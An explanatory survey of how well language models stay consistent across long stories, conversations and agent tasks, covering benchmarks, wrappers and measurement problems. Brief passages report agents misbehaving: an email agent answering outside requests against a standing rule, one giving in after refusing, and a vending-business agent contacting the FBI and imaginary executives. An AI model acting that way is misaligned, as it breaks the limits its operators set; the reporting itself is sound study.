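# Coherence over time in language models: consistency in long outputs, external wrappers, and what training can do

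## What does it mean for a language model to stay coherent, and what counts as a wrapper?

A language model is a program that takes text, such as a question, the opening of a story or the record of a half-finished job, and produces a plausible continuation. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Coherence over time means that the statements, facts, goals and rules in a long output, conversation or task stay compatible from start to end. Coherence fails when a character's eyes change colour between chapters, when a travel plan includes a hotel for the night after the flight home, or when a coding assistant deletes a file that the user told it to leave alone two hours earlier.

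Developers address such failures by training the model and by surrounding it with software that stores notes, checks drafts and repeats instructions. Whether good training could replace that software is an open question. A fair amount of the disagreement arises because people use "coherent" for several different abilities and "without a wrapper" for several different arrangements.

### How a model produces text

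A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the software appends it, and the model starts again on the lengthened text. For a prompt $x$, the probability of an output $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

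Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. In a plain run, the model cannot go back and change page 2 if page 40 turns out to need something different.

A model's context window is the text it can read at once. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares it to "working memory" and explains that everything counts towards it, including the answer in progress. In late 2026 the larger Claude models had a window of one million tokens and could return up to 128,000 tokens per request, roughly the length of a novel.

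Information outside the context window can affect the output only through the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts these weights, and *SoftModel* (2026) describes them as usually "updated in training, then held constant in service". So when a model writes that Anna lives in Oslo, its weights don't change. The sentence is only in the context window, and if it drops out, the model can no longer use it.

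One way to keep track of a story's facts is to train each new one into the model's weights as the story goes along. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training twenty invented facts, one after another, into Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then asking about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when each fact was trained as a single repeated sentence, and 46% when each was trained with 24 varied examples. The original model answered 91% correctly when given the fact in its prompt, though under more lenient grading. Larger models may well do better at learning facts in their weights, but a short story establishes twenty facts in its first few pages, so for now a text's own facts have to be kept in the context window.

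Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same objective to a chosen set of example outputs, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scorer gives each attempt a number $r(x, y)$, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, contrasts fine-tuning, which makes a per-token update, with reinforcement learning from human preferences, which works on the whole response. Imitation can teach consistency only to the extent that the examples are consistent and the next-token objective captures that consistency. A score on the whole output could directly penalise a contradiction between page 2 and page 40, provided that the scorer detects it.

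Reinforcement learning also popularised written-out reasoning, or "thinking". *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes that models trained with rewards that a program can verify usually write a reasoning trace before the answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens in the same context window. A model can use it to draft a plan, find a conflict and fix it before the answer begins, without an outside program. Anthropic's servers, which are outside the model, keep earlier thinking in the window for recent Claude models and strip it for most older ones.

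### Four kinds of coherence

A set of statements is logically consistent if they can all be true together. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) repeats the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes to whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no to whether a sparrow has feet. Any two of these answers are compatible, but all three can't be true together.

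A consistency error is a passage that contradicts something the same output has already established. If Anna has brown eyes in chapter 1 and green eyes in chapter 9, the contradiction is obvious once the two sentences are side by side. The hard part is finding the earlier sentence, which may be sixty thousand words back.

Keeping track of facts that change is a separate problem. If Anna gives the cellar key to Ben in chapter 3 of a story, "Anna has the key" and "Anna does not have the key" are both true, at different times. It would be a mistake for her to take the key from her pocket in chapter 4 if nobody had given it back. A checker that flags opposite sentences would wrongly flag chapter 3, and a writer who merely repeated the earlier fact that Anna has the key would get chapter 4 wrong. Board games, bank balances and software projects also involve facts that change and have to be tracked.

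Coherence also means following goals and rules and maintaining a persona. The user asked for the present tense, no violence, and a sour old lighthouse keeper as narrator. If the narrator turns cheerful halfway through, the model has departed from the request, but no statement in the text contradicts another. An instruction is neither true nor false, so the test has to compare what the model does with what the user asked for. A model that remembers details such as eye colour can still fail to maintain a persona.

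A text can pass on all four counts and still be false. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defines negation consistency as never asserting both $p$ and $\neg p$, and implication consistency as asserting $q$ whenever one asserts $p$ and $p \to q$. Its "factuality" consistency requires that a knowledge base outside the text entail the answer. A biography could say, without contradicting itself, that Marie Curie was born in Vienna, walked to school along the Danube and later revisited her native Austria, but she was born in Warsaw. Checking a text for contradictions can show that some of its statements are false, but it can't confirm that any are true. A model trained only to be consistent with itself would therefore keep an early mistake through the rest of the text.

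### When every pair fits and the whole does not

Consider three statements from the story:

1. Every key opens the cellar.
2. Anna has a key.
3. Anna cannot open the cellar.

Statements 1 and 2 go together: Anna can get in. Statements 1 and 3 go together as well, if Anna has no key. So do 2 and 3, if some keys do not fit and hers is one of them. But 1 and 2 imply that Anna can open the cellar, and 3 denies it, so all three cannot be true. A checker that compares the sentences two at a time finds nothing wrong. (A human editor might rescue the passage by adding that the lock has rusted, which amounts to withdrawing statement 1. Natural language leaves room for such repairs, and judges of consistency will sometimes disagree for that reason.)

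Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, use three statements about a train for the same purpose: it arrives at eight or at nine, it does not arrive at eight, and it does not arrive at nine. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, call such a group a minimal unsatisfiable subset, meaning that it is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one member is removed. They also show, using graph colouring, that the group can be much larger than three. A simpler example is a text in which ten guests must sleep in nine bedrooms, and which states for each of the 45 pairs of guests that the two have separate rooms. Any 44 of these statements can be true together, but all 45 cannot.

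This makes complete checking laborious. A text with 200 statements contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples, and checking them all would still miss the inconsistency in the bedroom example.

Real contradictions often have this shape because one of the statements is common knowledge and is left unwritten. In 2022 an engineer at a company that used language models to write fiction published two small experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. In one, the text repeatedly described the narrator's friend Sally as a man, and the continuation called Sally "she", which directly contradicts a stated fact. In the other, Sally had no arms. Three friends waved hello in turn, and then Sally waved too. "Sally has no arms" and "Sally waved" conflict only if we add the unwritten premise that people wave with their arms.

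### What counts as a wrapper

The engineer's near-term advice was to stop expecting self-consistent text and work around the limitation. Much of the field did so, and the view lasted. One commenter on *How do I design long prompts for thinking zero shot systems* (2025), a question on the forum LessWrong, wrote that long-term coherence typically needs specialised scaffolding that builds up a record of the story's world as the story unfolds. They added that a model with a long enough context, and no loss of recall across it, might not need the scaffolding.

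A wrapper is a program outside the model that decides what the model reads, stores or checks its output, or calls it repeatedly. Developers also call it a "scaffold" or "harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of a harness in the literature. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a strict definition with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that reach an external environment; active management of the context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A program that only accumulates the history fails the third condition, and de Macedo calls it a "naive wrapper". For questions about coherence, a scale based on how much of the remembering and checking the outside program does is more useful than a strict definition.

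A single call with no wrapper is at the bottom of the scale, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats it as the degenerate case of an agent. The next step up is a plain loop, which *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes. It was written by Earendil, which makes the coding agent Pi. The program sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the user's message. The model returns a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The program opens the file, appends the contents and sends the entire conversation again. It doesn't select or evaluate what it sends, so the conversation grows until it no longer fits in the context window and the request fails.

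Compaction avoids the failure by replacing older history with a summary. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that checks the accumulated context after every tool result and compacts it if it exceeds a threshold. The model then loses access to any earlier detail the summary left out, such as a promise. An external memory goes further by storing details in files or a database, such as the characters, their eye colours and the current owner of the key. The wrapper retrieves these entries when they seem relevant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classifies the context window as short-term memory, a scratchpad as working memory and a database as long-term memory.

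The most elaborate wrappers use separate planners and checkers to draft the outline, inspect each chapter and send faulty ones back. These can be calls to the same model, calls to another model, or ordinary code. If a checker removed the contradictions, the finished book is evidence of how coherent the whole system is, but gives little evidence about the model that wrote the chapters.

Users cannot always tell where on this scale they are. For example, Anthropic offers compaction on its own servers, so a customer's program can send one message after another without any memory code.

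Seemingly small differences in the wrapper can greatly change a model's score, so the model's name alone does not predict it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a September 2026 test on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the wrapper preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction. The games measure more than coherence, but a player who loses what earlier moves revealed will play badly.

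### Three readings of "trained, without a wrapper"

The claim that training has made a model coherent without wrappers can mean three things, and each calls for different evidence.

(a) *One pass with no outside program* is the strictest reading. The model writes the whole output from a prompt in one uninterrupted run, with written-out reasoning if it has learned to use it. This reading suits a novel or report within the output limit, but it cannot apply to a job that requires tools, because some program has to run them and return the results.

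(b) The model may use *a trained skill inside a simple loop*. It has practised working with a growing history, its own notes or its own summaries, and a thin program supplies them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states that the company trains its models with earlier reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. The benchmark's official wrapper discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages. According to OpenAI's July 2026 figures, retaining the reasoning and summarising the conversation instead raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is consistent with a skill that depends on its training conditions, but it does not measure the effect of the training, because OpenAI changed only the wrapper. Measuring that effect would require running differently trained models in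 the same loop.

(c) *A wrapper used only to make training data.* An elaborate program plans, drafts, checks and revises a long text. The developers keep only the original request and the final version, and fine-tune a model to go from one to the other in a single call. O'Neill and colleagues tested a small version of this with single facts. A frozen copy of the model read the fact in its instructions, and the model in training learned to match that copy's output without reading the fact. After twenty facts, it answered between 13% and 31% of the questions about earlier ones, depending on the variant, compared with 46% for direct fine-tuning on varied examples. Some of what the frozen copy had read therefore carried over, but much was lost. The mechanism is the same for long texts, but the figures do not transfer, because a habit of checking one's story is different from a fact about an invented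 metal.

Reading (c) is about where an ability came from, while (a) and (b) are about how the model runs. A developer can therefore train a model on novels produced with a wrapper, then ship it to write in one pass without one. "No scaffolding" would then describe how the shipped model runs, but not how it was trained.

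## How often do models contradict themselves in long texts?

The most direct way to measure coherence without a wrapper is to ask a model for a long story in a single call and count the contradictions. *Lost in Stories*, by Li, Guo and colleagues, did this for about thirty models and writing systems, using a benchmark called ConStory-Bench that came out in March 2026. Li, Guo and colleagues took stories from seven public collections and had o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, turn each one into a request for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of the 2,000 requests, 751 give little more than a premise, such as a dog with pancreatitis who has to give up table scraps. The rest supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

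A program called ConStory-Checker then searches each story for errors, again using o4-mini. It has separate instructions for each of five categories: timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. For each category, it extracts passages that look likely to conflict, compares them in pairs, and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records both quotations, where they occur, and why they conflict. In one story, it found that Dorian has blue eyes in paragraph 6 but that he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes" in paragraph 17.

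The five categories divide into 19 subtypes, some of which cover errors other than contradictions, such as a mystery the story never returns to or slapstick in a funeral scene.

### The scores

The main measure is the number of errors per 10,000 words, which Li and colleagues call consistency error density. For a story with $e$ errors and $w$ words:

$$\text{density} = \frac{e}{w / 10{,}000}$$

A story with three errors in 12,000 words has an error density of 3 / 1.2 = 2.5 per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average of its stories' densities, so one error in a 2,000-word story (5.0) raises the score five times as much as one error in a 10,000-word story (1.0).

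| Model or system | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words per story | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| SuperWriter | 0.674 | 6,036 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |
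| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 averaged 0.09 detected errors per story, or about one in every eleven stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about one in every six stories, though its stories were much shorter, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than one in every three. LongWriter-Zero is trained for long outputs, while SuperWriter and DOME write in several steps. None of the three beat the best ordinary models, but the same underlying model wasn't run with and without the extra steps, so we can't tell from these scores whether the steps helped.

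At face value, the best model of 2025 had almost stopped contradicting itself at this length. That depends on how much the checker catches.

### Which errors, and where they fall

Most of the detected errors concerned factual details and time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.224 factual errors and 0.128 timeline errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.017 characterisation errors. Most models also did worst on open-ended requests, where they had to invent nearly everything. Claude scored 0.670 on those and 0.387 when continuing an existing opening. GPT-5 instead did worst (0.188) on stories whose beginning and ending were fixed in advance.

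Across all the outputs, factual errors correlate weakly with characterisation errors (0.304) and world-building errors (0.255), while style errors barely correlate with any other kind. The correlations may not reflect a common mechanism, since a weak model or a long story could produce more errors of several kinds at once.

The number of errors grows roughly in proportion to length, so the number per word stays about level, at least up to 10,000 words or so. The number of possible conflicts grows faster. Each new passage could contradict any earlier one, so doubling a story's length roughly quadruples the pairs that could conflict. If errors grew at that rate, the number per word would double too. Li and colleagues report a correlation between length and errors of 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures measure how closely the points follow a straight line,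 not how steep the line is, so they don't show that DeepSeek's errors accumulate faster.

For most subtypes of contradiction, the original fact appears, on average, a fifth to a quarter of the way through the story. The gap between the fact and its contradiction is largest for geography, at 31% of the story, and smallest for switches of narrative perspective, at about 5%. In a 9,000-word story, 31% is about 2,800 words, so the original fact was still well inside the context window when the model contradicted it.

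Li and colleagues also describe contradictions as clustering between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. Only two of the seven subtype averages they report fall in that range, and most are between 34% and 41%. An average near the middle wouldn't show a cluster there anyway, since errors spread evenly over a story would also average 50%. The lower averages are a little surprising, because later passages have more to contradict. Perhaps the checker catches fewer errors towards the end.

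The last finding concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is 0 bits if one token is certain and 1 bit if two are equally likely. Li and colleagues measured it for two small open models. In Qwen3-4B's stories, entropy averaged 1.07 bits over the whole text and 1.28 bits in the passages with errors, a rise of 19%. For Qwen3-30B the rise was 12%. They conclude that a program could monitor entropy and trigger a check when it is high. That might work, but the comparison doesn't account for the type of passage. Passages that introduce names, dates and numbers are probably less predictable than average even when they are right, and they are also where factual errors occur. A better test would compare wrong details with correct details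 of the same kind, and report how many errors the program would catch and how often it would flag correct text.

### How good is the checker?

To validate the checker, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 from each category. The checker found 550 of them. It did worst on narrative style, where it found 70 of 200, and found between 114 and 125 in each of the other categories. If it misses the same share in ordinary stories, GPT-5's true rate would be about one error in six stories. But it may miss a larger share there, because deliberate errors may well be more blatant than accidental ones.

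False alarms are harder to judge. The checker flagged 622 passages, of which 72 matched no planted error, so its precision was 88%. Precision could be lower on ordinary stories, which have far fewer errors to find than these, with five planted in each. The 72 unmatched flags come to 0.36 per story, about the same as the checker's total for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four times its total for GPT-5. Some of the 72 may be real mistakes that Qwen made unprompted, since the checker detects an average of 0.27 errors in Qwen's ordinary stories. Someone would have to read the flagged passages in ordinary stories to find out what share of the reported errors is real.

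Two of the five detections that Li and colleagues print as examples look doubtful. In one, a narrator says that he has hitchhiked since he was twenty-one, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later that he has been doing it for about six years. Both statements are true if the conversation takes place in 1996, but the checker treated the decade as the length of his travels. In the other, the narrator lives beneath a ruined opera house, and the story also describes a night when the opera house was full, which reads like a memory from before it fell into ruin.

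*When Stories Evolve* (2026), a benchmark of stories set in simulated worlds, has a stricter rule that probably wouldn't count either case as inconsistent. A new passage counts as inconsistent only if the earlier text states or unavoidably implies a fact, the new passage conflicts with it about the same thing at the same time, and nothing in the new passage reconciles the two.

The checker did much better than the human readers. Two professional web novelists found 17.1% of the planted errors according to the paper's text, or 13.9% according to its table. However, they were paid one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. At that pace, a reader could easily miss that a journey took three days in one scene and a week in another. The result shows how well people proofread in a hurry, and a careful editor might do far better.

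The counting rule also leaves out some errors. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026), which followed the released code, describes the benchmark's count as the number of *subtypes* with at least one error. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) gives the same formula. If four characters change eye colour in one story, the four changes count as one error because they are all appearance mismatches.

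Comparing passages in pairs can also miss contradictions that appear only when several statements are combined. Given the three statements about Anna and the cellar key, the checker could label every pair consistent and report nothing. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) avoids this problem by defining a continuity error as a statement that is false if all the *other* statements in the story, taken together, are true. A fuller version of the definition adds readers' beliefs about the world, such as that people wave with their arms. By this definition all three statements about the key are errors, so an editor still has to decide which one to change.

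### Can models find plot holes at all?

Ahuja and colleagues also tested how well language models detect such errors in human-written stories. To create an error, they took a fact from the first act of a story, had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. Human readers checked that each result had a plot hole. The main test set has 207 such stories and 207 untouched ones, averaging 731 words.

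Models of early 2025 struggled with these, and more written-out reasoning did not reliably help. On a harder set, with stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, almost all the models did about as well as guessing when asked whether a story had a plot hole. The stories in ConStory-Bench are often more than twice as long as the longest of these. The two results are compatible because ConStory-Checker has detailed instructions for each category and its test stories had several planted errors, while Ahuja and colleagues planted one moderately important change in a folk tale. But they suggest that a checker that catches obvious errors may still miss subtle ones.

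The same study compares machine writing with human writing. Ahuja and colleagues had models summarise classic short stories and adapt them to modern settings, then ran their best plot-hole detector on all three versions. It flagged plot holes over 50% more often in the summaries than in the originals, and over 100% more often in the adaptations. The detector makes mistakes, but it makes them on the originals too, so the comparison is more informative than a count from machine text alone. The ConStory-Bench scores cover only machine writing, and a human baseline would make them easier to interpret, because published novels also contain continuity errors.

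### Newer models and longer stories

In September 2026, Wan and Chen tested two newer models by having them write stories of about 10,000 words in a single call. GPT-5.6 Luna made 5.4 errors per 10,000 words when errors were counted by subtype, and 8.0 when every reported contradiction was counted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 6.2 and 9.3. Taken literally, these results would make GPT-5.6 Luna 48 times as inconsistent as GPT-5, an older model from the same company.

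It is much more likely that the measurement changed. Wan and Chen rewrote the judge's instructions, and other systems also have higher error rates on recent versions of the test. DOME had 1.03 errors per 10,000 words in March, but in Wan and Chen's test it had 6.9 when running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 9.6 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports error densities "in the low single digits" for an elaborate writing system running on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. On the March version of the test, even 1.0 would be worse than plain Claude Sonnet 4.5's score.

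Comparisons between models under one judge are therefore more useful than the absolute rates. A strong model might contradict itself once in eleven stories or five times in each. The difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to publish the stories, and a careful human count on the same stories would help to settle which rate is right.

A judge can miss a larger share of the contradictions in longer stories. Wan and Chen had a judge read whole stories written by an early version of their own system. The density of contradictions it reported fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar amount again between 50,000 and 100,000. It fell because the judge couldn't list every contradiction in so long a text, not because the writing had improved. Their remedy is to place a marker before about the last 10,000 words and have the judge report only the errors that appear after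 it, using everything before it as evidence. The judge then has a similar amount of text to search at every length. Without some such correction, a low density for a whole novel may show only that the judge missed most of the errors.

### Stopping short, skipping and repeating

A model can also look consistent by writing less than the user asked for. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both had 0.09 detected errors per story in ConStory-Bench, but GPT-4o's stories averaged 1,241 words, despite an instruction in capitals to follow the requested length strictly. Dividing by length separates the two models (0.711 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-4o against 0.113 for GPT-5), but it doesn't account for how much easier a short story is to keep consistent. In a story of 1,200 words, the model never has to match a detail from 6,000 words earlier, yet an 800-word story with no errors gets the same error density of zero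 as an 8,000-word one. Density can also make a long story look too consistent, since, as *ConWriter* (2026) points out, the extra length can dilute a small number of errors.

Li and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which gives each story a quality score of $w/(1+e)$, where $w$ is the number of words and $e$ the number of errors. They rank all the models' stories for the same request by this score and average each model's ranks. This rewards length heavily. A 9,000-word story with one error scores 4,500 and ranks above a 4,000-word story with none. LongWriter-Zero has an average rank of 5.45, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 7.79, although its error density is more than twice as high. *When Stories Evolve* instead reports how much of the planned story a model produced as a separate figure. If generation fails halfway, the missing part counts as neither consistent nor contradictory.

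Failure to finish was a bigger problem in earlier models. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tests models on outputs of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, such as a year of diary entries, a year of menus, or a plan for a hundred-floor skyscraper. The requests include instructions for particular places in the output. In the skyscraper plan, for example, floor 34 must have a gym, floors 1 to 9 must be a shopping mall, and every tenth floor from the twentieth must have a garden. The benchmark tests whether a model follows instructions rather than whether it contradicts itself, but it covers planning documents as well as fiction.

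In the shorter version, GPT-4o mini completed 97% of the floors, days and other parts but followed only 33% of the specific instructions. The larger GPT-4o completed 67% of the parts, partly because it sometimes gave a few examples instead of the whole plan. Across models, accuracy declined once the output passed about 4,000 tokens, and recurring instructions, such as those for the gardens, caused the most trouble. About 45% of the long outputs contained significant repetition. The diaries also contained common-sense errors, such as San Francisco staying warm through December.

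A single good output doesn't show that a model is reliable, so He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, ran each request five times. They measured relative variation in length by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. When they asked for a story in 100 sections, with a target of about 20,000 words, LongWriter-8B averaged 6,320 words with a variation of 45%, and GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words with a variation of 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a variation of only 1.9%, but it wrote about 176 words every time. They call this sort of result "pseudo-stability".

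Some models stopped after a few sections with a polite closing remark, and others skipped from an early section to the last or repeated text in a loop. Every model failed when asked for more than 50 sections. When asked for 500 sections, 100 of them with special requirements, no model got more than 40 of those 100 right. Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

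Newer models are better at meeting a requested length, though unevenly. In Wan and Chen's test, 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's first attempts came within 20% of the requested 10,000 words, compared with 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. On average, Luna took 1.3 calls to produce an acceptable story and DeepSeek took 1.9. So even this "direct" writing relied on a very simple wrapper, a program that discarded stories of the wrong length and asked again.

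## Do models lose the thread in long conversations and long tasks?

A model writing a story from a single request has all its instructions before it starts. In a conversation, the instructions often arrive a few at a time, and in a long task the model also has to keep track of changes in its environment as it works.

### One instruction, five messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a user gives an instruction in pieces. In one example, a school arithmetic problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The next four messages mention, in order, his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers before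 the last message will probably say three hours, but the right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

The experiment covered six kinds of task, and 15 models from 2025 or earlier attempted each instruction ten times. For most of the tasks, GPT-4o mini simulated the user. It revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The tested model was not told that more pieces would follow.

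Rewording an instruction can lose information, so as a control the models also received all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. On average they scored 95.1% as high with the list as with the original instruction. When the same pieces came one turn at a time, scores fell by an average of 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, scored as follows out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
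|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries of documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

If anything, the scoring favoured the split version, because a model could answer after every message and keep its best score. Every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens, and most needed fewer than 8,000, so the models did not run out of space in their context windows.

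The models tended to answer too early, filling the gaps with guesses, and then build on those guesses even after the real details arrived. Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.1 on average when it first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 39.7 when it did so in the last fifth. Early guessing may not have caused the lower scores, because the instructions that invite it may also be harder. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. The two models that write out their reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the rest.

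The models often stayed consistent with their own earlier answers at the expense of what the user had said. When the simulated user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn, scores improved by 15–20% but stayed below those for a single message, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

### Less able, or less reliable?

Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to reliability. Let $S$ be the set of ten scores that a model gets on one instruction. They define aptitude $A$ as the 90th percentile of those scores, and unreliability $U$ as the gap between the 90th and the 10th:

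$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Suppose a model always solves nine of ten instructions and never solves the tenth. When the instructions come in pieces, its average drops from 90% to 60%. If it now solves six of them in every run and the other four in none, aptitude falls from 90 to 60 and unreliability stays at 0. If it instead solves the same nine as before, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, aptitude stays at 90 and unreliability rises from 0 to 90.

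The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction averaged 50 points.

The way these measures are defined makes this result more likely, though. Four of the six tasks have right-or-wrong answers, and on those, an instruction that the model solves in only two of ten runs has an aptitude of 100. If a model's chance of success fell from 95% to 50% on every instruction, its measured aptitude would barely change. It is probably safer to say that the models could still do most of the tasks but could no longer be relied on to succeed in any single attempt.

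Splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to make GPT-4o less reliable. In a smaller test with 31 complicated instructions, its unreliability was 19 points when the whole instruction came at once, 49 when it came in two pieces, and 71 when it came in eight.

In February 2026, Laban's team repeated the main test on models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The true improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new baseline as performance with the pieces in one message, whereas the 39% was relative to performance with the original instruction. Against the one-message baseline, the old loss would have been about 36%.

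Both figures depend on simulated users, who never change their minds, misunderstand a term or give up in frustration, and who always supply all the necessary information by the last turn. Laban and colleagues therefore expect real conversations to go worse. They might also go better, because a person who read "three hours" could reply that Jay's snowballs are melting, and the simulated user rarely made such corrections. The tasks also have answers that a program can score, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse a model does when a novelist explains a plot over ten messages.

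### Instructions that fade

A model has to follow some instructions for a whole conversation, even if nobody mentions them again. For example, a company might give its assistant a rule, or a user might ask it to play a character.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident with an email agent, a model that uses tools to operate a mailbox. At the start of the session, someone told it never to respond to requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns of routine internal mail, it replied to a polite enquiry from outside, even though the instruction was still in its context window. In another incident, an agent refused a series of requests and then gave in under sustained emotional pressure.

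Wang and colleagues attribute the first lapse to inattention to an instruction far back in the history. That is plausible, but the agent might also have answered an equally polite message on the first turn. One lapse after hundreds of turns also doesn't show when lapses become likely. Researchers would have to test the same rule at regular intervals in many conversations and compare the results with fresh conversations. The same method would work for a persona. Researchers could ask the sour lighthouse keeper a neutral question at turns 10, 100 and 500, and have readers rate how sour each answer is without knowing which turn it came from.

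### Running a vending machine

Long tasks make it easier to see a model lose track of what it is doing, because its mistakes affect later steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, tests models on running a simulated vending machine business in which every step is simple. The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, have a second agent fill the machine and collect the cash, and set prices. A full run lasts 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but the run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the model's net worth at the end.

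The wrapper was a basic loop. At each step the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could store notes in three kinds of database.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907 and GPT-4o $335, less than it started with. One person who played for five hours finished with $844, but their run covered only 67 simulated days, compared with 222 for o3-mini's longest. Results varied a lot between runs. Claude's worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it didn't sell a single item. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended.

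In its shortest run, Claude acted as though an order had arrived when it hadn't yet, so the second agent had nothing to put in the machine. Claude also misremembered the rules and assumed that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. For long stretches, o3-mini did nothing but wait for the next day. Even in its most profitable run, Claude ordered new products when it could have restocked from its own storage.

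Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when the small context window filled up and when a run went wrong, and they conclude that memory limits weren't the cause. The finding is evidence against a sudden collapse when the window fills. However, a window of 30,000 tokens was probably full for most of a long run, and a model could do well for weeks before it needed a fact that had dropped out. Ruling that out would require checking whether the information the model needed was still in the window when it made each mistake.

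### Newer models in business

Andon Labs has since made the test harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, a figure based on calculation rather than human play. The best models earn only a small fraction of that.

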